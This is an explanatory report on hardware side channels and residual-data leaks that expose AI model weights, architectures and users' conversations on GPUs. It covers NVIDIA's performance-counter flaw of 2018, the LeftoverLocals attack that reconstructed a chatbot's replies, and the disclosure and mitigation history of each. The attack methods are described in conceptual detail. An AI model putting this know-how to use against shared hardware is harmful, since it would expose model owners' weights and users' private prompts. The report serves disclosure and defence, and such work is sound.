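# Hardware side channels that leak AI model weights and activations: disclosure and mitigation

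## How AI hardware leaks, and how flaws in it are reported

A hardware side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that lets an observer infer data they have no permission to read. A chip draws more power for some operations than for others and gives off faint radio signals as its circuits switch, and a program runs slower when a neighbouring program has pushed its data out of a cache. Cryptographers have studied such effects since the 1990s because attackers can use them to recover secret keys. The same effects occur in *accelerators*, the chips or parts of chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Accelerators include graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the matrix units inside some ordinary processors.

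An accelerator holds two kinds of data worth protecting. *Weights* are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), cites an estimate that training models such as GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the chip computes from each input, so they carry traces of whatever the user typed or uploaded. A large model has billions of weights, unlike a cryptographic key, which is short and has a fixed length. Weights also leak to different degrees in different layers, so a successful attack can recover far less than the whole model.

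### The path of one layer

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer mainly multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU does this multiplication. Both matrices start in the chip's main memory, a stack of fast memory called HBM. The chip copies them in chunks into a much smaller on-chip memory and then into the matrix unit, which multiplies an 8 by 128 block of activations by a 128 by 128 block of weights. The results go back to main memory in chunks. The copying overlaps with the arithmetic, so the matrix unit rarely has to wait.

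Data takes much the same route on a GPU, though the names differ. A program launched on a GPU, called a *kernel*, moves data among several memories, which MLC's *GPU Execution Model* classifies by which threads can access them. Global memory is accessible to the whole device, shared memory to one group of threads on one of the GPU's processors, and registers to a single thread. Some programming frameworks call shared memory "local memory".

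A language model has to read all its weights from main memory again for each new token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, which gives an observer repeated chances to capture them. In the textbook's example, 200 billion weights of two bytes each are spread over 32 TPUs, so every chip reads 12.5 gigabytes per token, which takes about 10 milliseconds at best. The same weights can therefore cross the same wires up to a hundred times a second while the model writes. Weights and prompts also usually reach the accelerator through the host computer's memory and over a comparatively slow link, so a weakness in the host's processor can expose a model that runs almost entirely on another chip.

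| Stage | What passes through it | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Host and link | Weights, prompts and outputs on their way in and out | Timing of shared caches and of the driver; taps on the wires |
| Main memory | All weights, and activations between layers | Old data after reuse; flipped bits; the pattern of reads and writes |
| On-chip memory and registers | Chunks of weights and activations | Old data that the next program can read; competition for cache space |
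| Matrix unit | Products of weights and activations | Power draw and radio emission; duration, if the chip skips zeros |
| Write-back | The results of the layer | The order and size of writes to memory |

The memory addresses in the last row contain no weights, but they can help reveal a model's structure. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on a custom accelerator with fully encrypted memory that could start from the addresses alone. The encryption hid the values but not how they moved in and out of memory. One layer writes its results and the next reads them immediately, so the change from writing to reading marks the boundary between the two layers. The size of each block then narrows down the layer's dimensions.

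### Four kinds of leak

In a *side-channel* attack, the attacker only observes the system. They may time their own memory accesses to learn which parts of a shared cache another program has used, or record a chip's power draw while it multiplies. These measurements are indirect, so the attacker needs statistics or prior knowledge of the model to recover data from them.

In a *covert channel*, a sender and a receiver deliberately use the same kind of effect to communicate when the system forbids it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), another survey, describes the sender as a trojan and the receiver as a spy. For example, malicious code inside a company's software could signal secrets to an accomplice's program on the same chip. Researchers often build a covert channel first because its speed shows how much information a shared component can carry under good conditions.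 In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) sent about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors between two isolated parts of an NVIDIA GPU. At that rate, a password or a prompt would take a moment to send, while the 400 gigabytes of the model in the textbook's example would take about twelve years.

A *residual data leak* occurs when one program leaves data in memory or registers and the next program can read it. The attacker reads the values directly and needs no statistical analysis. This can happen when GPU local memory is not cleared between kernels. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* rates these leaks as less effective on CPUs than on GPUs because CPUs generally separate programs more strictly.

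In a *fault attack*, the attacker changes stored or computed values. They can disturb the chip's voltage or clock, or access one row of memory in a way that flips bits in a neighbouring row, which is called Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory gives some protection against Rowhammer. The immediate effect of a fault is that the model computes incorrectly. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a fault can also expose internal states that passive observation would never reach. However, fault attacks often leave traces that a defender can detect.

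These four have little in common physically, but vendors and operators handle them with the same procedures. The same security team receives reports about uncleared memory and radio emission, and it can respond to either with a new driver, new firmware, a changed setting or a warning to customers. Operators can install the update, change the setting or stop strangers from sharing the machine. The common catalogues don't separate the four sharply either. *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025), from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of weaknesses, lists uncleared data, poor isolation of shared resources, physical side channels and voltage glitches together. The catalogue's entry on uncleared data, quoted by SecurityWeek, expressly includes the moment when execution passes to a different user, which happens constantly on a shared GPU.

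### Three attackers

How serious a leak is depends on who can exploit it. The attacker with the least access is a *tenant*, a user who shares a machine or chip with others who do not trust him. A tenant can run his own programs but has no administrator rights and no physical access to the hardware. Cloud companies worry about tenants most because anyone with a credit card can become one.

NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) separates tenants on one GPU by dividing the chip into up to seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's documentation, each partition has its own compute units and its own path through the memory system, with separate cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. NVIDIA advertises the partitions on its current chips as "fully isolated". That is true of the components it lists, but the partitions share others. Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied the Grace Hopper, a module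 that joins an NVIDIA CPU to a GPU. Its hardware counters record which regions of the CPU's memory the GPU uses often, and the driver then moves that data closer to the GPU. All partitions share one pool of counters and, when tenants work in containers, one driver. A tenant can therefore detect a neighbour's activity from delays in the movement of the tenant's own data. In some cases, a tenant learned something even about a neighbour who was using only the CPU.

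An *administrator of the host* controls the operating system and the driver. On an ordinary server, he hardly needs a side channel because he can copy the weights from memory or disk. Side channels become useful to him under *confidential computing*, a set of hardware features that encrypt a running workload's memory and shut out even the machine's operator. Because customers pay for this protection to avoid having to trust the administrator, any leak he can observe counts against the product.

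A *person with physical access* can attach probes to the board or hold an antenna near the chip. Accelerators in cameras, drones and cars are used in places where the owner cannot guard them, and technicians have access to those in data centres. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* notes that such an attacker does not always need to know how the device works inside.

Local and remote attackers can sometimes use the same type of signal. Someone with physical access to a chip can measure its power use with an oscilloscope, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that stole a model's inputs remotely, through power effects on programmable chips in the cloud.

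### What an observer can learn

Exact weights are the most valuable target and the hardest to extract. Physical attacks usually involve running the model many times on known inputs while recording its power draw. The attacker predicts how the draw would vary for each candidate value of a weight and keeps the value that best fits the recordings. This can take hundreds to millions of recordings, and errors in an early layer distort everything recovered after it. Many companies adapt a published model by training only a small set of weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. *Kraken* (2026), a paper on electromagnetic attacks, notes that an attacker then has to extract only that small set, since he can download the rest.

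The *architecture* of a model is the number, type and size of its layers and the connections between them, but not the learned weights. It is useful to an attacker largely because attacks on weights commonly assume that the attacker already knows it. Even partial knowledge helps a great deal. In one attack that Mohammadi and colleagues review, cache timing reduced the possible architectures of a well-known image model from 5.4 trillion to 16.

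Activations, prompts and outputs belong more to the user than to the model's owner, and leaking them breaches privacy even when the weights are public. An observer can learn private information without recovering this data exactly. A classifier trained on electromagnetic recordings could tell which handwritten digit a chip was processing about 88% of the time, without any knowledge of the model. Identifying free text is far harder, because there are only ten possible digits but vastly more possible texts.

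The least severe leaks reveal only the type or length of a workload. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which of several language models a neighbouring user was running with around 90% accuracy, and estimated the prompt's length to within 4.6 tokens on average, but did not recover any of its text. A competitor may want to know which model a company runs, and an attacker may use knowledge of when a model is active to time another attack, but it would be misleading to call this leak model theft.

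### From report to publication

*Coordinated disclosure* means that the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and that both sides publish on an agreed date. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor, the deployer who has to install the fix, and a coordinator who can mediate. A cloud company can be vendor and deployer at once. The process usually runs as follows:

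1. The reporter sends the vendor a description of the flaw and of the affected hardware, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw concerns several vendors, he can bring in a coordinator.
2. The vendor triages the report. Its staff check that the claim is accurate, decide whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability, and rank it against other work.
3. The parties keep the matter secret while they prepare a remedy. This period is the *embargo*.
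4. An authorised body, often the vendor itself, assigns a *CVE*, the public identifier of a recognised vulnerability. A severity score from 0 to 10 normally goes with it, and reflects among other things how close the attacker must get and what privileges he needs.
5. The vendor develops and tests the fix. Operating-system makers and cloud operators may have to build it into their own products.
6. Vendor and finder publish their advisory and their paper, and operators install the fix.

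The order of the steps in disclosure varies, and some overlap. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard, treats deployment as a separate phase after publication. Between publication and deployment, attackers can read about a flaw that many machines still have.

A vendor who decides at the second step that a report describes no vulnerability has little reason to continue to the remaining steps. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of Nazaraliyev and colleagues but did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak was coarse-grained and that tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink, the company's fast connection between chips. NVIDIA described the leak fairly, but its argument about NVLink does not apply to this attack, which works through the counters and the driver and, as the researchers replied, needs no shared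 link.

Embargoes are much longer for hardware flaws than for software flaws. In *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (2019), Thomas Gleixner, one of the Linux developers who handle such cases, put the project's embargo for an ordinary software flaw at 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and warned that hardware flaws could take far longer because their fixes depend on firmware. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) reports that Intel knew of one family of processor flaws for over a year before publication, whereas software flaws are usually patched within 90 days of discovery. The paper attributes long embargoes to incentives as well as technical difficulty, since no authority stops a vendor from delaying.

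The need for coordination is a real reason for the delay. Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* explains that a hardware flaw usually affects every operating system, so competing companies have to prepare their fixes in secret and release them together. The kernel developers want the embargo to last only as long as this work requires, and object to extending it to suit a conference talk. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every additional party involved and every week that passes, and that a second researcher may find the same flaw independently.

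### Workarounds in place of repairs

Unlike faulty code, a faulty circuit cannot be replaced once the chip has been sold. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes how a processor vendor can instead update the *microcode*, a layer of internal instructions, to change, add or remove a few of the instructions that programs use. Such a patch steers programs around the faulty circuit without fixing it, and usually slows them considerably. Accelerator vendors can make similar changes through the driver, compiler and firmware. Fixing the circuit itself requires a new generation of chips, and even that will not completely stop some leaks. For example, power draw varies with the data because of how transistors switch, so a new design can weaken the signal but not eliminate it.

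CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* distinguishes *remediation*, which removes a vulnerability, from *mitigation*, which only reduces its impact, and recommends treating mitigation as temporary. For a flaw in silicon, however, a mitigation may have to stay in place for the working life of the chip. Residual data leaks are the exception, because software can fix them by clearing the memory before the next program can read it.

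When a workaround slows the hardware, someone has to decide which workloads it should apply to. A *blanket mitigation* applies to every workload on a chip, a host or a fleet. For example, a cloud operator might switch on error correction for all its GPUs, regardless of what customers run on them. A *per-workload mitigation* applies only to the workloads that need it. The same operator might reserve a whole GPU for a customer with unreleased weights while other customers continue to share. The per-workload approach uses up less computing capacity if few workloads are sensitive, but the operator often can't tell which ones are.

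## NVIDIA's performance counters, 2018

Hardware performance counters are registers in a chip that count events while a program runs, such as memory reads or cache misses. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program with ordinary user rights could also use them to learn about another program on the same NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA first let administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters, and later made this the default.

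### How one program's counters reflect another's work

The GPUs in the study had counters for memory traffic, instructions, arithmetic units, caches and the texture units that handle images. A developer could see, for example, how much data a kernel wrote to main memory or how often it stalled waiting for data. The counters record only how many events occur, so they contain no weights or activations.

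Each program could read only the counts for its own kernels, but those counts still leaked information about other programs, because programs on the same GPU compete for the hardware whose events the counters record. If a spy program loads data into a cache and keeps reading it, nearly every read finds the data there while the spy runs alone. When a second program, the victim, loads its own data, it pushes some of the spy's data out, and the spy's next reads miss. The spy's counters record these misses even though the victim caused them. Competition for memory or arithmetic units changes the spy's counts similarly.

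Attacks on ordinary processors often work out which part of a cache the victim used. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered this virtually impossible on a GPU, because thousands of threads share small caches and it is hard to tell which thread caused a given miss. They instead used counter totals for each whole kernel. These totals contain no addresses, but they vary from one kernel to the next in a pattern that a classifier can learn to recognise.

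### Inferring the size of a neural network

To attack a neural network, the researchers had to run a spy program on the GPU at the same time as the victim network. They did this with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets kernels from different programs run side by side. They put part of the spy on each of the GPU's processors so that it would compete with the victim wherever the victim ran. The spy then launched a long series of kernels that used the caches, memory and arithmetic units, and recorded a set of counter values after each one.

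The victim was a program from the Rodinia benchmark collection that trained a neural network by back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. The researchers varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They reduced each series of counter values to statistics such as its average, spread and skew, then trained three standard classifiers to identify the size. Writes to main memory and misses in the GPU's second-level cache were among the most informative counters. The best classifier compared each new recording with the three most similar recordings in its training data. On average, 88.6% of its predictions of a given size were correct, and it identified 86.3% of the runs of that size.

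The paper overstates this result by describing it as reconstructing the network's internal structure. The experiment recovered only the size of the input layer and did not attempt to recover the number of layers, their types or any weights. For a model that takes images of a standard size, an attacker could often guess the input size without a side channel. The researchers also trained the classifier on recordings of the same program at the sizes it later had to recognise, so a real attacker would need to know which program the victim was running and record it in advance on similar hardware. All the reported measurements come from one graphics card, a GeForce GTX 745, although the researchers confirmed that the same channels existed on two other NVIDIA GPUs of different generations.

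The counters could leak more than this one number. In another experiment, a spy used them to identify which of 200 popular websites a user was opening, with 93% precision. The spy and the browser took turns on the GPU instead of running at the same time, but the browser's work still affected the spy's counters.

*Leaky DNN* (2020) used such turn-taking to observe models during training. When a GPU switches from one program to another (a context switch), the second program disturbs the caches and other shared hardware. The first program incurs a penalty when it resumes, and the size of the penalty depends on what the second program did. Training also repeats the same sequence of layers many times, so a spy program that misses something in one pass may catch it in a later one.

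### From an optional setting to a default

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and sent a draft of their paper to the security teams at AMD and Intel so that they could check their own GPUs. They presented the paper at a conference in mid-October 2018. NVIDIA was still planning its patch when the researchers' university publicised the work on 5 November (UC Riverside, 2018). In a notice that month, NVIDIA described the process as coordinated disclosure and promised a new driver. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2018-6260.

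On 22 February 2019, NVIDIA announced the updated drivers in its *Security Bulletin* (2019) and thanked the four researchers by name. The paper had been public for about four months by then, so despite the coordination, attackers could read about the flaw before customers had a fix.

NVIDIA rated the flaw 2.2 out of 10, or low, assuming that the attack is difficult, requires some action by another user, and leaks little confidential data. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 5.5, or medium. NVIDIA's assumption about another user fits a shared server less well than a desktop computer, because a tenant on the server can start the spy program himself, while a desktop user has to be tricked into installing it.

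Installing the new driver did not close the channel, because the counters could still be open to every user. The bulletin told customers to take further steps to restrict them. The Ubuntu changelog on Launchpad, where Ubuntu's developers track bugs, likewise describes the change to the Linux driver as a new parameter "to allow restricting" access.

NVIDIA soon changed the default, at least on Windows. Softpedia's *The release fixes Warp and Blend system hangs and crashes* (2019) reported on 21 March that driver 419.67 for NVIDIA's professional Quadro cards changed the default for access to the counters. The new default was presumably the one that NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* now describes, under which only administrators can use the counters. *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, in NVIDIA's Linux driver documentation, describes an equivalent default.

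The researchers had proposed a different remedy, which was to limit how often a program can take measurements and how precise the results are. They accepted that removing the counters would stop the attack, but developers need the counters. They tested the limits on a related channel, a function that reports how much GPU memory is free. A spy had used that function to identify websites with about 90% precision. In a test with 50 websites, a strict limit on how often the spy could call the function still left precision at about 40%, while rounding the reported memory to steps of eight megabytes reduced it to about 7%.

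The researchers expected similar limits to work for the performance counters but did not test them. Later work gives some reason to doubt that limiting how often the counters can be read would work. In *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, O'Brien Weiss (2023) predicted a network's architecture from aggregate GPU profiles instead of a series of readings over time. An attacker who needs only totals loses little by reading the counters less often. NVIDIA closed the counters completely to ordinary users, so it did not have to find a safe limit.

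### The cost to developers

The restriction should slow ordinary workloads little or not at all, because the driver only has to check a program's rights when the program requests the counters. It mainly affects developers. When the restriction is on, a user without administrator rights who runs Nsight Compute, one of NVIDIA's profiling tools, gets an error message and no measurements. This is a serious problem for someone writing kernels for AI models, because the counters show whether a kernel is waiting for memory or is limited by its arithmetic. Without them, the developer may not find out why the kernel is slow.

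Only an administrator can lift the restriction, either by running the profiler with elevated rights or by opening the counters to every user of the machine, according to *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's help page about the error message. On Linux, since driver version R565, a user can also profile with a narrower system privilege for performance monitoring. Version R610 added an option to open the counters to chosen users or groups.

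Some administrators open the counters to all users. ACSA's administrators turned the restriction off on all their servers because it was inconvenient for users, according to their *Modification Record*, a log of system changes they consider "not 100% safe". In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, Kambli explains to customers of the cloud company Crusoe how to do the same. Other administrators keep the counters restricted. In *Why profiler needs root permission?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of a computing cluster asked whether profiling really let someone spy on other people's programs, as the cluster's administrator had claimed when refusing access.

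The administrator of a shared GPU had good reason to refuse users access to the counters. On a server where many people have accounts, opening the counters lets any user measure the others' work, and the others may not know the counters are open. A customer who rents a whole machine and runs only their own programs can open them without exposing anyone else.

### Why the victim cannot choose the protection

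The restriction has to apply to the attacker's session because the attacker reads his own counters. A company cannot protect its model by changing a setting in its own program. Giving up its own access to the counters would not help, because the attack never uses that access. If the operator leaves the counters open to another tenant on the same GPU, that tenant can still observe the effects of the company's work.

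Whoever controls the shared machine has to restrict access to the counters, since an attacker has no reason to restrict his own. On a server with ordinary user accounts, this is the administrator. Many tenants instead work in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel. According to NVIDIA's help page, profiling inside a container works only if the administrator has opened the counters on the host or started the container with extra rights.

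Virtual machines need a different arrangement because a tenant is usually the administrator of their own machine and could remove a restriction that existed only inside it. For virtual GPUs, NVIDIA's bulletin therefore refers customers to the instructions for the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines and is outside tenants' control.

The finer permissions in driver R610 reduce the number of possible attackers, but victims still cannot opt out. Each permission applies to all the GPUs that the user can access, so an administrator who opens the counters to one developer may expose everyone who shares a GPU with that developer. NVIDIA also offers a narrower permission that covers only a user's own programs and excludes measurements of the whole device. But the 2018 spy needed only the counts for its own kernels, so this permission could still be enough for a similar attack if two tenants'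 programs run side by side.

### What the restriction left open

CVE-2018-6260 covers only the performance counters, not the function that reports free GPU memory, which the researchers had used to identify websites and to measure the time between keystrokes in a password box. This function is probably less dangerous for AI models than for browsers, because many AI programs reserve a large block of memory when they start and divide it up themselves. The amount of free memory therefore changes little while the model runs.

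Timing is a more serious gap, because programs on the same GPU still compete for its hardware when ordinary users cannot read the counters, and a program can detect this competition by timing its own operations. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had already listed timing as a separate source of leakage, and later attacks on NVIDIA servers need no counters. The restriction does make the attacker's work harder, since a single delay is less informative than a set of counters that separates cache misses from stalls and memory traffic. But a vendor cannot easily reserve clocks for administrators, because ordinary programs need them too. Naghibijouybari's team noted that giving each user a whole GPU or redesigning the hardware could limit the competition, but thought either would probably be impractical.

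## LeftoverLocals: data left in GPU local memory

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, disclosed that on many GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could directly read data that another program had left in local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this flaw, CVE-2023-4969, on an AMD graphics card to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

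### How the data stayed behind

Each of a GPU's processors, which AMD calls compute units, has its own small on-chip *local memory*. A kernel copies blocks of weights and activations into this memory, which works like a cache except that the program decides what to keep there. In *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of the same work, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) report that the card they attacked, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes in all.

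A kernel reserves local memory when it starts and releases it when it ends, but the affected GPUs did not reliably erase the contents. The next kernel, which could belong to another user, could read whatever was left by copying out local memory before writing to it. Any user who could run GPU programs could do this, usually without special privileges, and the kernel that read the data needed fewer than ten lines of code.

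Programming standards call the result of such a read undefined, so a correct program should never depend on it. The affected GPUs neither prevented nor logged these reads, and a victim had almost no way to notice the theft. Trail of Bits attributed the weakness to the GPU's origins in graphics, where speed mattered most, designs changed often, specifications stayed vague, and leaks had rarely done much harm. However, the standard for Vulkan, a programming interface for GPUs from many vendors, clearly forbids implementations from weakening the operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory.

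To find out which GPUs leaked data, the researchers ran two programs on the same device. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, and the other looked for that number in local memory it had never written to. The second program found the number on eight devices: three from Apple, three with AMD GPUs and two phones with Qualcomm chips. Data also leaked between users on Linux servers and between containers.

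### Reconstructing a model's answers

The victim in the main demonstration chatted with WizardLM, a public model with about 7 billion weights, through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attacker's process ran on the same GPU and repeatedly copied local memory in the gaps between the victim's kernels. Each copy captured up to 5.5 megabytes. The researchers put the total at about 181 megabytes per query, or one full copy for each of the model's 33 layers.

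The attacker first needed to know which model the victim was using. About half of each copy consisted of weights, so one pass through the layers leaked around 80 megabytes of them. That is less than 2% of the model, even in the compressed version the victim used, which stores each weight in about five bits. Listening for longer would probably not recover the rest, because local memory holds only the blocks that a kernel loaded last, and these may be much the same each time. But the attacker can compare the fragments with public models and, if he finds a match, download all the weights.

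The attacker then targeted the output layer, which determines the next token. For each token, this layer multiplies a matrix of weights by a single vector of activations. In this model, the matrix took up about 128 megabytes and the vector about 4 kilobytes. A fast kernel keeps the whole vector in local memory because it multiplies every row of the matrix by it. The attacker could therefore capture the complete vector, which he recognised by its layout in memory.

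Finally, the attacker multiplied the stolen vector by the weights from the public copy. The victim's GPU had just done the same calculation, so the result was the same token. Repeating this for every token let the attacker read the reply as the model generated it.

The stolen text contained some errors. The attacker's kernel duplicated a token when it ran twice in a row and missed one when it ran too late. Sometimes the attacker mistook other data for the output layer's vector and got a nonsense token. A slightly damaged vector could produce a related word. In a reply that named companies such as Google and Amazon, the attacker's version wrongly included Facebook. Sorensen and Khlaaf considered the text more than sufficient to understand the reply, but did not give an error rate.

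### Limits of the demonstration

The attack exposed a conversation but did not steal a secret model, because the attacker got the full weights from the public copy. If the weights had been private, the attacker would still have captured the vector but could not have turned it into words. A private model adapted from a public one might be an exception, because the public weights would still decode the vector if the adaptation left the output layer unchanged.

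Sorensen and Khlaaf had also changed the victim's software. When llama.cpp multiplied a matrix by a vector, it stored partial results in local memory, but not the input vector. They replaced this routine with their own, which followed common practice for fast GPU code. They wrote that a more complex method could have achieved the same with the original routine, but they did not demonstrate it. They showed that llama.cpp could leak a conversation when it used a well-optimised routine, which is a weaker result than an attack on the program as its users ran it.

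The researchers also assumed that identifying the model would be straightforward. This is plausible because independently trained models will not share long runs of identical weights, but telling apart several adapted versions of one public model could be harder.

The attacker also has to run programs on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that large cloud companies let tenants share a GPU without physically dividing it, but could not confirm this because the companies publish few details. On phones, the researchers could not run a listening app in the background, but the leak worked when the two apps ran side by side or when the listening app came to the foreground quickly after the victim's. Websites appeared to pose no threat because WebGPU, the interface that lets web pages run programs on the GPU, initialises local memory before a page can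 read it.

### Disclosure to seven vendors

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to the coordination centre CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later, CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December. AMD acknowledged the report on 14 September and Qualcomm a day later. On 22 September, the case also went to the Khronos Group, the consortium behind Vulkan, which put the researchers in touch with several vendors. In November, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time. It published on that date, 130 days after its report, and by then the vendors had responded in very different ways.

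| Vendor | Answer | Situation at publication |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Confirmed the flaw | No fix; AMD was still considering mitigations |
| Apple | None until 13 January 2024, then confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips | A laptop with the older M2 chip still leaked on 10 January |
| Qualcomm | Confirmed the flaw | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix; Google confirmed that some of its GPUs leaked | Customers had the new driver kit since December 2023 |
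| NVIDIA | Not affected | Tests found only zeros |
| Arm | Not affected | Tests found other values, which Arm said came from no other process |
| Intel | None | Tests found only zeros |

Apple had fixed some devices without telling the researchers. An iPad that had leaked in their first tests no longer did in January. The researchers suspected that NVIDIA's GPUs were safe because earlier academic work had found similar leaks in them. A clean test of one device proves little about a vendor's other GPUs. The only phone with an Imagination GPU that the researchers tested had returned zeros, but two days before publication Google told them that other Imagination GPUs leaked.

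In its public note, CERT/CC advised users to install their vendors' updates, but AMD did not have one yet. Google planned to release versions of ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, with workarounds for AMD and Qualcomm chips on the day of publication instead of waiting for AMD's drivers.

### Why a separate clearing kernel fails

The natural fix is to overwrite local memory with zeros after each kernel, which NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs already appeared to do. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, also cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but the researchers still found the leak there. Mesa's driver cleared the memory with a separate kernel, launched after the computation, that had to wait in the same queue as all other kernels. An attacker's kernel queued between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel could read the data first. Trail of Bits concluded that the computation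 and the clearing have to happen *atomically*, so that nothing else can run between them.

Victims can do this by clearing local memory at the end of their own kernels. They had no such option against the counter-based attack, where only the operator could restrict what the attacker read. However, most developers of AI programs do not write their own kernels. They use highly optimised libraries in which it is hard to tell where the code uses local memory. Even if a developer adds code to clear the memory, the compiler may remove it because nothing later in the program reads the zeros. Few tools exist for checking the compiled GPU code.

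### AMD's isolation mode

AMD added an operating mode to its drivers. According to AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, first published on 16 January 2024 and later revised many times, the mode stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on.

On Linux, the administrator does this with the `enforce_isolation` setting. According to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver then *serialises* access to the GPU, so processes take turns instead of running side by side. This applies to graphics as well as AI models and other computing work. Between processes, the GPU runs a *cleaner shader*, a small program that clears local memory and the general-purpose registers.

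The cleaner shader is a separate program, as Mesa's clearing kernel was. It avoids the same flaw because the driver controls which process goes next and makes it wait until the cleaner has finished, so an attacker's kernel cannot run first. Running processes one at a time probably also makes it safe to clear the whole GPU at once, since the cleaner could otherwise destroy values that another running process needed.

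An administrator can turn on the mode for a single GPU or, on AMD hardware that supports partitioning, for a single partition. An operator could therefore assign tenants with sensitive models to protected partitions and let other tenants continue to run in parallel. The administrator can also run the cleaner manually, for example when someone logs out of a computer that only one person uses at a time. Clearing at logout does not protect users who share a GPU at the same time.

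AMD added the cleaner to its GPUs in stages. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* links the first patches to the Instinct accelerators, which AMD makes for data centres. Later patches added support for other GPUs. In one, the AMD engineer Shanmugam extended the cleaner to two more versions of a GPU family. The code enables the cleaner only if the GPU's firmware is recent enough, so updating the driver alone may not enable the clearing.

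### From May 2024 to the targets of October 2025

AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, with a driver that protected virtual machines from each other on the MI300X, a data-centre accelerator. Later versions of ROCm, its software for running AI and scientific programs on GPUs, added protection between processes on the same machine. Virtual machines on the older MI210 had no protection from each other until 9 June 2025, when AMD released a new host driver to go with a firmware update.

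Owners of AMD graphics cards also had to wait for updated drivers. In November 2024, AMD changed the planned driver versions in its bulletin from 2024 to 2025 numbers. It released the Linux driver on 21 May 2025 and a Windows driver for the RX 7000 and 9000 series on 5 June. The card in the demonstration belongs to the 7000 series, so its Windows driver came out more than sixteen months after the researchers published the attack. In July 2025, AMD's bulletin still listed only a target of October 2025 for the Windows driver for the older RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega cards.

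AMD seems to have met this target for the RX 5000 and 6000 series. PT Security's vulnerability database entry *PT-2025-44339* (2025) reproduces AMD's release notes for a Windows driver from late October 2025, which list LeftoverLocals as fixed for "RDNA only". AMD introduced the RDNA family of designs with the RX 5000 series. The RX 7000 and 9000 series already had their fix, so the entry presumably refers to the two older series.

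AMD missed the target for Vega, an older design. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a related flaw with the same remedy, later gave targets of December 2025 for most Vega cards and November 2025 for the Radeon PRO VII. When AMD revised the bulletin on 23 February 2026, its table still listed both dates as targets. It also still listed October 2025 for the RX 5000 and 6000 cards, so AMD may simply not have updated these rows. The revision did list new drivers, dated 31 January 2026, for many embedded processors.

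These dates mark when an administrator could first turn on the mode. Under AMD's default settings, a computer with the latest driver can still leave data in local memory for the next process to read.

### What the mode costs

AMD expects the mode to slow a GPU that would otherwise run several processes at once, and says the slowdown depends on the number of processes. It expects the clearing to cause a smaller slowdown.

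Suppose that three processes each use 30% of a GPU and need one hour to run. If they run at the same time, they use 90% of the GPU and all finish after an hour. With the mode on, they run one at a time, each leaving 70% of the GPU idle, and the last one finishes after three hours.

The slowdown depends on the number of processes and how much of the GPU each can fill. If *n* processes each fill a share *s* of the GPU, running them one after another takes at most *n* or 1/*s* times as long as running them together, whichever is smaller. The following table applies this to processes that each take one hour alone.

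| Processes | Share of the GPU each can fill | Side by side | One after another | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| 3 | 30% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 times |
| 6 | 30% | 1.8 hours | 6 hours | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 100% | 3 hours | 3 hours | None |

These are upper limits. Processes that run together also compete for memory, so three of them would usually need more than an hour even without the mode. Trail of Bits wrote that GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next. Where they do, processes already take turns, so serialising them slows them less. A GPU that serves all users of a large model from one process should lose little capacity, while a GPU on which many people run small experiments could lose most of it.

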